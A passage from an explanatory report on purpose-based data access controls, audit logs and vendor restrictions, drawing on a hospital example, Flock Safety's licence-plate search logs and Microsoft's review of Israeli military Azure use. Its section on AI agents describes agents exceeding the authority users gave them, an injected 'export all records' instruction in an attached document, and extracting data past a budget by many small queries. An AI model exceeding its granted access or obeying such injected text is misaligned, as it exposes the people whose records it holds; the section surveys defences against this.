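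| Allowed | Administration | Administration | Scheduling | Billing |
| Prohibited | Immigration enforcement | Immigration enforcement | Immigration enforcement | Immigration enforcement |

For the address column, A* is administration, scheduling and billing. P* is immigration enforcement and, because prohibitions extend upwards, general.

A clerk asks for Rosa Lim's name, address and next appointment, and declares "scheduling" as the purpose. All three columns allow scheduling and none prohibits it, so the database returns the record.

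Next, a member of staff asks for Omar Haddad's address and declares "immigration enforcement". The database rejects the query because that purpose is in P*. It would also reject the query if the declared purpose were "general". If the billing team asked for addresses and appointment dates together, it would get neither, because the appointment column allows only scheduling and the database rejects the whole query if any column fails the check.

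The test takes little computation because Byun and colleagues gave each purpose one digit in a binary code, which lets a computer compare whole sets at once. With the digits in the order general, administration, immigration enforcement, scheduling, billing, the address column's allowed set is 01011 and its prohibited set is 10100. Scheduling is 00010. It passes because its 1 is in a position where the allowed set has a 1 and the prohibited set has a 0.

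The clerk exports the week's appointments to a spreadsheet in order to print letters. The declared purpose was true, and the database correctly allowed the query. On Friday a colleague forwards the spreadsheet to an immigration officer. The file contains names and addresses but no labels, and no software checks the purpose of sharing it. Byun and colleagues wrote that they were "not concerned with information flow issues", so their model leaves the same gap as Foundry's filters.

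An administrator can get around the ban more thoroughly without changing it. Suppose the hospital agrees to help the immigration agency, and an administrator adds a fourth purpose, "address confirmation", below "administration". Allowing a purpose also allows every purpose below it, so the new purpose is immediately allowed for the name and address columns. The database will then approve staff requests to look up Omar Haddad's address for the agency.

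Nobody has edited a label, and every column still prohibits immigration enforcement, so an inspector who read only the labels would conclude that the hospital's promise was intact. But the prohibition blocks only requests that declare the prohibited purpose or one directly above or below it in the tree. The same use can pass if the request declares any other purpose. Explicit prohibitions therefore give an organisation a weaker guarantee than Byun and colleagues argued, which was that nobody ever uses data for a given purpose.

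*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) identified the underlying weakness that most systems treat purposes as identifiers with no meaning. In the database, "address confirmation" is just a position in a tree. The paper proposed a second check on whether the purpose of an access can be achieved. This would catch a clerk who declares "scheduling" at a clinic that has closed, but not one who declares "address confirmation", because the hospital can achieve that purpose.

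### Declared purposes and real ones

The examples so far assume that staff state their purpose truthfully, but the clerk could declare "scheduling" while looking up an address for an immigration officer. Byun and colleagues acknowledged that asking users to state a purpose "requires complete trust on the users". They considered tying each application to one purpose, but complex applications serve several. They also considered inferring the purpose from context. For example, if someone in the shipping department opens a customer's address during working hours, the purpose is probably shipping. That guess is reasonable for most employees, but it fails when someone misuses access they normally need for their job.

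Earlier systems assumed that somebody could already label actions with their purposes. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), by Michael Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing, defines what it means to act for a purpose. The definition is based on planning, and they had set it out at length in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011). An action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose, whether or not it succeeds. For example, a doctor who orders a test to diagnose a patient orders it for treatment even if the test finds nothing.

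To use this definition, an auditor builds a model of the person's situation: the possible states, the actions available in each, the chance of each outcome, and a score for how well each action serves the purpose. (Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process.) The best plan has the highest expected total score, with later rewards counting for less. Tschantz and colleagues also ruled out plans with pointless steps. The auditor then compares two sets:

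- L, the sequences of events that could have produced the log.
- B(*p*), the sequences that could result from the best plans for purpose *p*.

If L and B(*p*) have nothing in common, the person was not acting for purpose *p*. If they overlap, the person may have been.

Their example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The hospital lets doctors send records out only for treatment. In the model, the first X-ray is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the doctor must send the image to the practice, which reaches a diagnosis 80% of the time.

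If the log shows that the doctor sent an X-ray that had already settled the diagnosis, the auditor has found a violation, because sending it only delayed the diagnosis and no optimal treatment plan would include that step. If the X-ray was inconclusive, sending it was the best choice both for treating the patient and for making the doctor money, so the log cannot show which purpose the doctor had. Tschantz and colleagues called this "tenable deniability" and thought it practically impossible to prove from a log that someone obeyed a purpose rule.

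The clerk has the same kind of deniability. Rosa Lim has an appointment on 3 March, so looking up her address fits scheduling, whatever the clerk did with it afterwards. Searching for Omar Haddad is a little odd because he has no appointment, but perhaps the clerk was trying to book one. One search rarely settles whether the clerk was scheduling, but a long enough pattern sometimes can. A hundred searches for people without appointments, followed by no bookings or letters, would be hard to explain as scheduling.

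A hospital can try to restrict access by purpose without knowing each user's intent, by assigning a purpose to each role and admitting only roles with an appropriate purpose. Tschantz and colleagues examined this approach, which Byun had also used, and found that it works only if every action open to a role fits the role's purpose in every situation. It suits a hospital that opens all records to doctors to avoid delays in emergencies, but it cannot distinguish a doctor treating a patient from the same doctor looking up a neighbour.

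The method also has a practical weakness, because it assumes that honest people choose the best plan, which they often don't. A tired clerk who opens the wrong record would look suspicious. But the definition leads to good advice, which is to replace rules about motives with rules about actions wherever possible. A hospital that worries about doctors profiting from referrals can forbid referrals to their own practices or require a second opinion. One that worries about immigration enforcement could likewise forbid staff to give any outside agency an address without a court order. The hospital would still have to want to enforce the rule, but a breach would be easier to recognise.

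### Pipelines and AI agents

Engineers have since made purpose checks work on a larger scale. Meta (2025) published code that checks a data-processing job against the purpose limits of every dataset it reads. If the job's purpose conflicts with any of those limits, the system marks the data flow as unsafe. This deals with part of the problem in the hospital example, because the check covers every dataset used to build a new one, not just a single query. But fine-grained rules can complicate queries. *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025) found that enforcing 1,000 rules about matters such as time, place and purpose can add up to 3,000 conditions to a single database query.

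AI agents create a new version of the problem. An agent is a language model that uses software tools on a person's behalf, often with all of that person's permissions. If the clerk asks an agent to list next week's appointments, the agent might also be able to export every address in the hospital. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that completing a task does not show that an agent stayed within the authority the user gave it.

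*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes software that derives a temporary permit from the user's request. If the user asks for a summary of this month's records, the permit covers reading and summarising those records, and the software hides the export tool from the agent. The permit can narrow the agent's existing permissions but never widen them. An attached document containing the words "export all records" does not affect the permit, because the software bases it only on the user's own message.

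In 306 trials with language models, the system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted some unsafe proposals as drafts, at rates of roughly 9% to 27%. A stricter version eliminated these drafts but made the agents considerably less useful. Zhu and Wang concluded that the main difficulty was turning what the user had written into a precise enough permit.

Even a perfect permit would control only the agent, not the clerk using it. Zhu and Wang deliberately defined intent as what the user writes, not what the user privately wants. If the clerk types "find Omar Haddad's address" and has permission to see it, the permit will cover the search, no matter who is waiting on the phone. Zhu and Wang also assume that the organisation's general permissions are correct, and their system does not try to stop malicious server operators.

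Agents also make it easy to collect a lot of data through many small, legitimate queries. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) addressed this by giving each approved task a budget for the data it can release. A hospital might approve an agent to contact 200 patients and set the budget accordingly. The agent could split its work into fifty queries or delegate parts of it to other agents, but all of them would draw on the same budget. Asking for the same data twice would not use any more of the budget.

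In tests, Wu's system took 22 to 144 times as long as a direct query and could handle only 55% of 40 queries written by a language model. It also limits the data the agent receives but not what the agent can infer from it. Someone who wants a hidden number can ask whether it is above or below a series of values, and under Wu's default limits, 64 such questions are enough to recover any 64-bit value. The budget would make a mass search of patients' addresses much harder to disguise as routine work. But the software relies on the judgment of whoever approved the task, so a hospital could approve a budget large enough to cover every patient.

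Another approach is to keep unnecessary data away from the agent. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) proposes checking the purpose and the relationship between the two parties before any personal information leaves its holder, then sending only what the task needs. It cites AirGapAgent, an earlier design that limits an assistant's access to personal data in the same way, so that an attacker cannot manipulate it into revealing the rest. This would help with Palantir's problem of filters that stop applying once rows reach a model, because the model would never receive the data that the task doesn't need.

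An agent might also give auditors evidence they rarely have about people, because it can write down its plan. Tschantz and colleagues had to infer a doctor's plan from the doctor's actions. But an agent's written plan would at best show what the clerk asked it to do, not why the clerk asked.

### Could a hospital tie its own hands?

These controls work well within an organisation. They can keep the billing team out of appointment records and prevent a developer from quietly copying marked data into an open dataset. If the hospital divides the permissions on a marking among several people, even a dishonest administrator would need help to get around it.

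These controls don't bind the hospital itself, which can add members to the marking, approve a "stop_propagating" instruction or create a fourth purpose. They would bind the hospital only if someone outside it held one of the permissions.

Foundry separates the power to remove a marking from the right to see the data, so a hospital could give that power to a patients' organisation, which could then veto a removal without reading anyone's records. The organisation would also need sole control of the permission to manage the marking. Otherwise the hospital could add its own staff as members or give someone else the power to remove the marking.

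Even that would restrict only the copy of the data inside the platform. The hospital would still have the original records in its own systems, and could load them again without the marking or send them to the immigration agency by another route. If it ran Foundry on its own servers, its engineers would also control those servers.

Palantir could control the settings instead. Customers already need Palantir to configure classifications, which are off by default. But a government buys classifications to protect its own secrets, so it wants them to work. A hospital that had changed its mind about immigration enforcement would ask Palantir to change the settings, and under a contract like the NHS's, Palantir would have to follow any lawful instruction to do so.

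## Audit logs and who reads them

Access rules cannot stop a clerk who is allowed to see an address and lies about why they want it. An audit log might expose the clerk afterwards, because it also records actions the rules allow. But someone has to read the log, and on most platforms the customer decides who does.

### From a search to a decision

Suppose the hospital clerk opens Omar Haddad's record in Foundry and downloads his address. According to Palantir's *Audit logs*, each log entry contains the user's ID, the time, the product, the data involved and whether the request succeeded. It also has at least one category, such as "dataLoad" for viewing data or "dataExport" for exporting it from the platform. The clerk's actions would produce entries in both categories, which a reviewer could read about 15 minutes later.

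Audit log entries identify the clerk only by an ID, because looking up names would slow down logging, so a reviewer has to match the ID to a staff directory. A user can fake some of the fields that show where a request came from. The standard entry also has no field for the reason for a request, which a reviewer would want to know.

Palantir's *Monitor audit logs* describes how an investigation might go. An analyst gets an alert about unusual activity on an account and pulls up everything the account loaded in that period. The analyst then checks which datasets were involved and whether the user exported any of them, and finally asks the user what the work was for.

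The outcome depends on that last step. The clerk will say the address was for an appointment letter, and the analyst can check whether anyone booked an appointment or sent a letter. If the clerk says instead that a manager approved the search for an immigration officer, the analyst will probably close the alert.

Palantir leaves customers to judge whether their use is appropriate, even on the platforms it hosts and monitors: "Only you can ensure that usage of your platform is appropriate". Microsoft also has only a limited view of its customers' content.

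### Asking for a reason first

Foundry can collect the missing reason through a tool called Checkpoints, which asks users for a justification before they take a sensitive action. According to Palantir's *Checkpoints*, the tool can cover more than 60 actions, including exporting data, logging in and adding someone to a group.

Two of the company's privacy engineers, Jagasia and Wee, presented the idea at a conference in 2021 in *Lightweight Purpose Justification Service for Embedded Accountability*. They argued that legal reviews and log analysis took place too far from the people using the data, who had few reminders of the rules in their daily work. Their service gave developers four simple commands: create a prompt, fetch it, save a user's answer, and retrieve the answers for review. Each record linked the answer to the user, the action, the data and the wording of the prompt.

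Jagasia and Wee said the prompts reminded users of policy and gave reviewers more context, but they gave no figures on whether misuse fell. They also warned that storing justifications creates new privacy risks for employees.

How useful a prompt is depends on its settings. Palantir's *Configure checkpoints* lists four ways to answer: ticking a box, typing a reason, choosing from a menu or signing in again. An administrator can require typed answers to match a pattern, such as the format of a case number, but otherwise the software accepts any text. The administrator can also let users reuse one of their five most recent answers, so a clerk could give "rescheduling" as the reason each time without retyping it.

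Administrators can exempt particular users or groups. A prompt set for an organisation's members doesn't appear to guests from other organisations, so if the hospital gave an immigration officer a guest account, the officer wouldn't see it. The hospital could attach a different prompt to the data's location.

By default, only the user who wrote the answers, the administrator of the space that holds the data, and the organisation's data governance officer can read them. According to Palantir's *Review checkpoint records*, the customer can create roles for other reviewers. A hospital could give such a role to an outsider, but the software doesn't require it.

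### Who could alter the log

A log is weak evidence if the people it records can edit it. Palantir designed its log storage to be append-only, so the system can add entries but users cannot change or delete them. As an exception, Palantir's support staff help erase information that a customer must remove for legal reasons.

Customers have more control over copies of the log. An administrator who exports it to a Foundry dataset can pause the export or have old entries deleted from the dataset on a schedule. Neither action affects the original archive, but if a hospital hosts Foundry itself, its engineers might be able to delete entries from the archive too.

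The hospital could guard against this by sending a copy of the log elsewhere. Palantir lets outside security systems collect new entries continuously, so a regulator with the right credentials could have its own copy within minutes. If the hospital later deleted an entry, the two copies would no longer match.

Even a log that nobody can alter will faithfully preserve a lie. The choice of reader therefore matters at least as much as the storage:

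| Reader | Misuse they are well placed to find | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own reviewers | Staff breaking their employer's rules | They are unlikely to challenge a use that management approved |
| The vendor | Odd patterns across many customers | It rarely knows the reason for a search, and it wants to keep the customer |
| A regulator | Illegal uses, including ones that management approved | It has to obtain the log and have staff to read it |
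| Journalists and campaigners | Lawful uses that the public never expected | They see only released records and cannot stop a search |

### How much there is to read

Suppose staff at a large organisation run 1,000,000 queries in a year and 100 of them are improper. An auditor who reads a random 1% of the log will read 10,000 entries, which on average include one improper query. There is a 37% chance that the sample includes none (0.99 to the power of 100). Even if the auditor reads one, it may look like any other address search.

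Software that flags suspicious queries does much better. Say it catches 90% of improper queries and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones:

- True alerts: 90% of 100, or 90.
- False alerts: 1% of 999,900, or about 9,999.
- Total: about 10,089 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real.

The auditor reads about as many entries as before and could find 90 improper queries instead of one. But there are about 111 false alarms for each real case. At five minutes an alert, reviewing them all would take one person about 21 weeks, and after a few hundred harmless searches even a careful reader may start approving alerts without checking them. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,090 alerts, one in 12 of them real, so reducing false alarms would help the auditor more than catching the last ten improper queries.

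The calculation treats each query separately, so it overstates how hard some kinds of misuse are to find. If one clerk made all 100 improper searches, the auditor would need to recognise only one of them and then look up the clerk's other searches. Finding one would not help the auditor find the rest if 100 different clerks had made one each.

Relying on audit logs also assumes that everyone agrees on which queries are improper. Palantir advises customers to establish a baseline of normal behaviour and look for deviations. This is a good way to catch someone using a stolen password, but if a hospital runs searches to help the immigration agency every day, those searches become part of the baseline.

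### What Flock Safety's logs revealed

The best test of these ideas comes from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells roadside cameras that record the licence plate and appearance of every passing car. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), the company has installed more than 120,000 cameras, and 7,000 law enforcement agencies use the system. An officer enters a plate or description and a reason for the search, and the software returns the times and places where cameras recorded the car.

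By default, only the agency that pays for a camera can search its data. Most customers share more widely, according to a 2025 letter from Senator Wyden's office, which had questioned the company. Agencies can see in their own logs who has searched their cameras, so a records request to one small town can expose searches by police on the other side of the country.

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that local police were running searches for ICE, which had no contract with Flock. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE accessing Flock automated license plate reader cameras* reports more than 4,000 immigration-related searches. The agencies that owned the cameras had shared access with other police forces, which used it to help ICE.

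Logs from three police departments then showed that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border agency, was also searching the network directly. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reported that one department had not realised it was sharing data with the agency. Flock paused its trials with federal agencies. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, its chief executive, Langley (2025), wrote that the company had reviewed the same logs and found that some of its public statements were inaccurate. Flock corrected those statements only after outsiders had read the logs, which it had held all along.

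The best-known abortion case began with two log entries from Johnson County, Texas. An official had given the reason as "had an abortion, search for female", and the second search covered 83,345 cameras across 6,809 networks. Police said they were searching for a missing person. The log revealed the search, but not that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and consulted prosecutors about charging the woman. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found this in documents it obtained later.

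In November 2025 EFF published an analysis of logs it had collected, covering more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. About 20% of the searches, or roughly 2.4 million, had a vague reason such as "investigation" or "suspect", so a reader could not assess them from the stated reason. EFF separately found more than 80 agencies using stereotyped terms for Romani people in their searches, often without naming a crime.

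In 2026 EFF reported more mundane uses. Twenty-six agencies had used the network for noise complaints. School police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district, and these made up over half of all their searches between January 2025 and March 2026. Buford's officials defended the checks as a way to stop residency fraud. The checks would not have stood out in software that compared the school police with their own normal behaviour.

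These counts depend on what officers chose to write. They miss any protest search that an officer concealed by writing "investigation", and they may include some legitimate work. EFF acknowledged that some of the protest searches may have followed real crimes. One police chief told the group that "Employment Background" was a poor choice of words for an inquiry into a possible breach of a protective order.

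### Filters, menus and case numbers

Flock responded to the disclosures with a series of changes to the search form:

| Date | What Flock added | How an improper search could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A filter that blocks forbidden search reasons | The officer types something vague |
| July 2025 | An option for agencies to require case numbers | The agency leaves it off, or the officer reuses a number |
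| December 2025 | A compulsory menu of offence types | The officer picks a different offence |
| April 2026 | Optional software that flags unusual searches | The agency doesn't use it, or dismisses the alert |
| By January 2027 | Compulsory case numbers and flagging | The officer reuses a real number, or the agency dismisses the alert |

The first filter checked the words an officer typed and was meant to stop searches that state law forbids, such as abortion-related searches of cameras in Illinois. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, officers soon found that the software would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe".

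Many officers had never taken the reason box seriously. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* reported reasons such as "LMAO" and "idk" in the released logs. Collins (2026) took the headline *I don't remember the case number leave me alone* from a log entry.

Flock Safety's menu, which Thomas (2025) announced in *Offense Type Dropdown*, replaced free-text search reasons with standard categories based on the FBI's crime statistics. Flock argued in *Policy Pulse* that the menu would give the public "a sharper view into why a search occurred". It prevents officers from entering reasons such as "hehehe", but they can still choose any category. Have I Been Flocked, a campaign site that publishes released logs, noticed that the options included "City Planning/Traffic Analysis".

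The menu may even make the log less useful to outsiders. The typed reason is now optional, so the official in Texas could choose a homicide category and leave the box empty. The entry would look more professional but would not show that the search concerned an abortion.

The biggest changes came in August 2026, about a week after the Washington Post reported that at least 50 officers had faced accusations, charges or convictions over misuse of licence plate readers. Many had tracked partners or former partners. Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that Flock will make every officer enter a code linking the search to a case, with an override for emergencies that triggers a review. All police customers will also have to use its flagging software. Flock has been working on a way to lock out officers whose searches look abnormal until someone reviews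 the searches.

A case number is an improvement on a typed reason because a reviewer can open the file and check whether the car is connected to the case, but someone has to do that check. EFF warned in 2025 that officers could reuse legitimate numbers for unauthorised searches, and software that checked only whether a number existed would not catch those searches.

Flock will also let each agency choose the types of offence for which outsiders may search its cameras. A city could allow searches for stolen cars and block those for immigration enforcement. This is purpose-based access control, but an officer helping ICE could get around it by selecting another offence.

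### The company's reply

Flock has maintained that its customers own the data and must supervise their own staff. Its communications chief said in 2025 that it was not the company's job "to police the police", a remark that Senator Wyden's office called part of a "see-no-evil approach".

Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, defended the delay in making safeguards compulsory. He told the Post he had hoped local lawmakers would require the optional features, "and they haven't". Only about a third of agencies had turned on the flagging software. He also argued that the misuse cases prove the logs work, saying in the interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, "It's that Flock actually found cops that abused their power".

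He has a point, since police would have had much more trouble proving these cases without a record of each search. But the known cases don't indicate how many others went undetected. The ACLU objected that the software might be catching 95% of offenders or 5%. The 90% catch rate in the calculation above was an assumption, because Flock hasn't published one. Flock also keeps its criteria secret so that officers can't learn to avoid them, but it could still let an independent evaluator test the software without making the criteria public.

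Flock told Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating the industry, that it keeps no "single consolidated count of confirmed customer misuse", according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason*. Customers decide whether a search was justified, so Flock often cannot tell whether an alert was right.

### Independent of whom?

Some cases support Langley's faith in internal review. In August 2026, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees, including four officers, over allegations that they had searched for friends and family and let an outside officer use the city's cameras. The department said it discovered the misuse through Flock's audit function, which was still voluntary.

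In other cases the agency missed the pattern or its leader was the suspect. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm that keeps a list of such incidents, describes a Florida deputy who allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. Reporters noticed odd patterns in the department's audit data and discovered the searches. In Georgia, prosecutors charged a police chief who had searched his ex-girlfriend's license plate hundreds of times. In some towns the chief also administers Flock and could be the person who receives alerts about his or her own searches.

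A log exposes misuse only if someone independent of the user reads it, and how independent that person must be depends on the misuse. A supervisor is independent enough to catch an officer stalking an ex-wife. But it was outsiders who exposed the immigration searches and residency checks, because a supervisor does not guard against uses that the department itself supports.

The evidence on deterrence is weaker, because nobody can count the searches that officers decided not to run. Logging alone did not deter everyone. Flock told legislators in New Mexico that it kept the reason and user number for every search indefinitely, yet officers typed jokes and looked up the same person hundreds of times. They may have assumed that nobody would read the log. Comparing similar agencies before and after they turned on automatic review would give better evidence.

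Public scrutiny can also change what people write instead of what they do. After EFF asked a police department in Ohio about its school residency searches, the department defended the searches but promised to change how it documented them. That change could make its log more accurate, or it could only make the log less embarrassing to the department.

A hospital could not make its logs as open as Flock's. An entry showing that someone opened Omar Haddad's file in a cancer clinic would reveal his illness to anyone who read it. A regulator or a patients' organisation could read such a log in confidence, but it would need enough access to check entries against appointments and letters. The hospital would have to grant that access voluntarily or be compelled to by law.

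The outsiders who read Flock's logs could not stop a search, but their findings prompted an audit by Illinois's secretary of state and an inquiry by two members of Congress. Some cities went further and cancelled their contracts. By mid-August 2026, a campaign group's tracker listed more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that had cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched off their cameras since the start of the year. Switching off the cameras ends their use for finding missing people as well as for immigration enforcement.

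## Choosing and suspending customers

Cities that disliked what Flock's logs showed could cancel their contracts. A vendor can also choose which customers to supply and when to stop supplying them, without relying on access rules or logs that the customer controls. But a contract can remove the vendor's right to stop, as NHS England's does.

### Approval before the sale

Under its Limited Access programme, Microsoft approves uses as well as customers. It extended the programme to face recognition in June 2022. Any customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, can still check whether a photo contains a face. To match the face to a person, a customer has to apply, choose its intended uses from Microsoft's list, and agree to keep to the ones Microsoft approves. The list includes checking someone against an identity document and letting staff through a door. US police departments cannot qualify,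 because Microsoft has refused to sell them face recognition since 2020.

Amazon's restriction depends mainly on who the customer is. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it barred police for a year from using the face comparison feature of Rekognition, its image analysis service. In 2021 it extended the ban until further notice. The ban covers police departments' criminal investigations but not searches for missing people, and police can still use Rekognition's other features. When the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure indicated a breach. Both companies still had these restrictions in their published terms in 2025.

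Amazon's rule is easier to check, since a vendor usually knows whether its customer is a police department. Microsoft's rule has a better basis, how the customer will use the service, but it relies on the customer to describe that use honestly. For example, a hospital might get approval to use face recognition to unlock its drug storage room, then a year later connect the same service to the camera at its main entrance to look for people an immigration agency wants to find. Microsoft could notice the extra traffic and ask about it, but each request would look much the same as before, with one face compared against a list.

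Palantir chooses customers more by their politics than by their intended uses. It has told investors since 2020 that it generally avoids customers whose conduct conflicts with its mission of supporting Western liberal democracies and their allies. It also says it does not seek business with the Chinese Communist Party or host its platforms in China. These policies exclude some governments entirely but do not limit what an accepted government does with the software. Israel's defence ministry is a customer. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), Palantir says the Israeli military's AI targeting systems are independent of its technology and existed before it announced a partnership with the ministry in 2024.

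A vendor learns much more about a customer's purpose if it reviews individual requests. Microsoft did this briefly for the Israeli government after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. In its statement on the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said it provided "limited emergency support" to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying others. Such review was possible for a few weeks of special help, but would hardly be practical for ordinary cloud storage, where customers upload data without seeking approval each time.

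### The calls on Azure

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The reporters had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained internal Microsoft documents.

According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit had used its own servers to store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store the calls of the whole population. He met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit on a separate area within Azure. Sources said the project's goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

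The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the archive had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

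Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians. It said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military said Microsoft had never worked with it on "the storage or processing of data". That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

Microsoft had already investigated the ministry. In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, it reported no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It warned that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. But the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's servers, and a vendor has the most control over what happens on its own servers. On 15 August, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington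 & Burling.

### A review that never opened the files

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that two principles guided the second review: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers therefore worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

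They found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September 2025, 50 days after the article, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services.

Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance is hard to enforce without looking at customers' data, because billing records don't show whether a customer is storing phone calls or satellite images. The records could confirm where the ministry stored data and roughly how much, but Microsoft learned from journalists what the data was for. Smith acknowledged this when he thanked the Guardian for reporting that drew on sources with information Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments.

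According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This is a sensible method for a vendor that refuses to read its customers' files, because the vendor can act on strong outside evidence unless the customer has a good explanation. Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer.

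Privacy commitments don't fully explain why Microsoft missed the problem in May, because it used its own records in September. The first review may have been narrower, since the public allegations then were mostly about targeting and physical harm. But some Microsoft employees were well placed to guess what the unit was doing. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", and that the unit had told Microsoft it was running out of server space for audio files.

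*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that senior Microsoft figures worried that some Israeli employees had not been fully open with headquarters. Several people who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. The inquiry also examined whether staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military after the October 2023 attack. The people best placed to recognise the misuse therefore had reasons not to report it.

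The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left in May 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked his departure to an investigation into the ministry's use of Azure, and reported that several managers responsible for governance had also left. It also reported that use by other military units was under investigation and that Microsoft France would temporarily run the Israeli business. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reported that company sources denied that Microsoft France would take over.

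Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and Microsoft promised five improvements:

- stricter review of national security work before it signs a contract;
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from certain foreign governments;
- periodic reviews of how its usage policies apply when a project or the political situation changes;
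- more guidance for employees on acceptable use;
- better ways to report concerns, including an anonymous channel called Trusted Technology Review.

These steps should help information reach headquarters sooner. None of them lets Microsoft see what a customer stores, so the company will still depend on what its staff notice and are willing to report. In August 2025, Microsoft promised to publish the review's factual findings. The five-page summary covers them in a few paragraphs and leaves out how much data was involved, which unit lost access, and why several managers had left.

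### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 had probably moved much of the archive before Microsoft disabled the subscriptions. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that the unit appeared to have moved the surveillance data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reported that up to 8,000 terabytes had been stored there.

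Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment. Privacy International's *Big Tech's bind with military and intelligence agencies* states that the government "apparently" moved the data to Amazon, but the public evidence that the data left the Netherlands is stronger than the evidence that it went to Amazon. Microsoft's final summary cites press reports of a plan to use a competing cloud.

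The Israeli military played down the effect. An official told the Associated Press that the decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces (carried by SecurityWeek as *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*). Other officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the move and backed up its data.

A US court case suggests that the backup was incomplete. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the October 2023 attack. Their evidence includes six recordings from the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. According to The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* (October 2026), a Shin Bet document submitted to the FBI says Israeli authorities have been unable to access the original files since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the cloud services that held them.

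The defence has asked the court to halt the authentication of the copies, and no ruling had emerged by mid-October. If the document is accurate, the suspension had practical effects. One of them, which Microsoft presumably did not intend, was to cut off access to evidence in a criminal trial. A vendor that disables storage at short notice cannot know everything the storage is used for, particularly if it has promised not to look at the contents.

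The ministry kept its other Azure services. The Associated Press asked how Microsoft would prevent the military from moving the same surveillance work to any of the hundreds of other subscriptions it controlled, and Microsoft would not answer. Disabling a subscription blocks only that account. To stop the surveillance work itself, Microsoft would have to recognise it when it reappeared under another account name, using the same billing records that had not alerted the company the first time.

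The commercial relationship later shrank. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The ministry's contract is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want a smaller one. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) had said that moving to another provider would take time, partly because Azure offered real-time processing and advanced pattern recognition as well as storage. The military appears to have completed much of the move in under eight months.

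### A check on governments, or a foreign kill switch?

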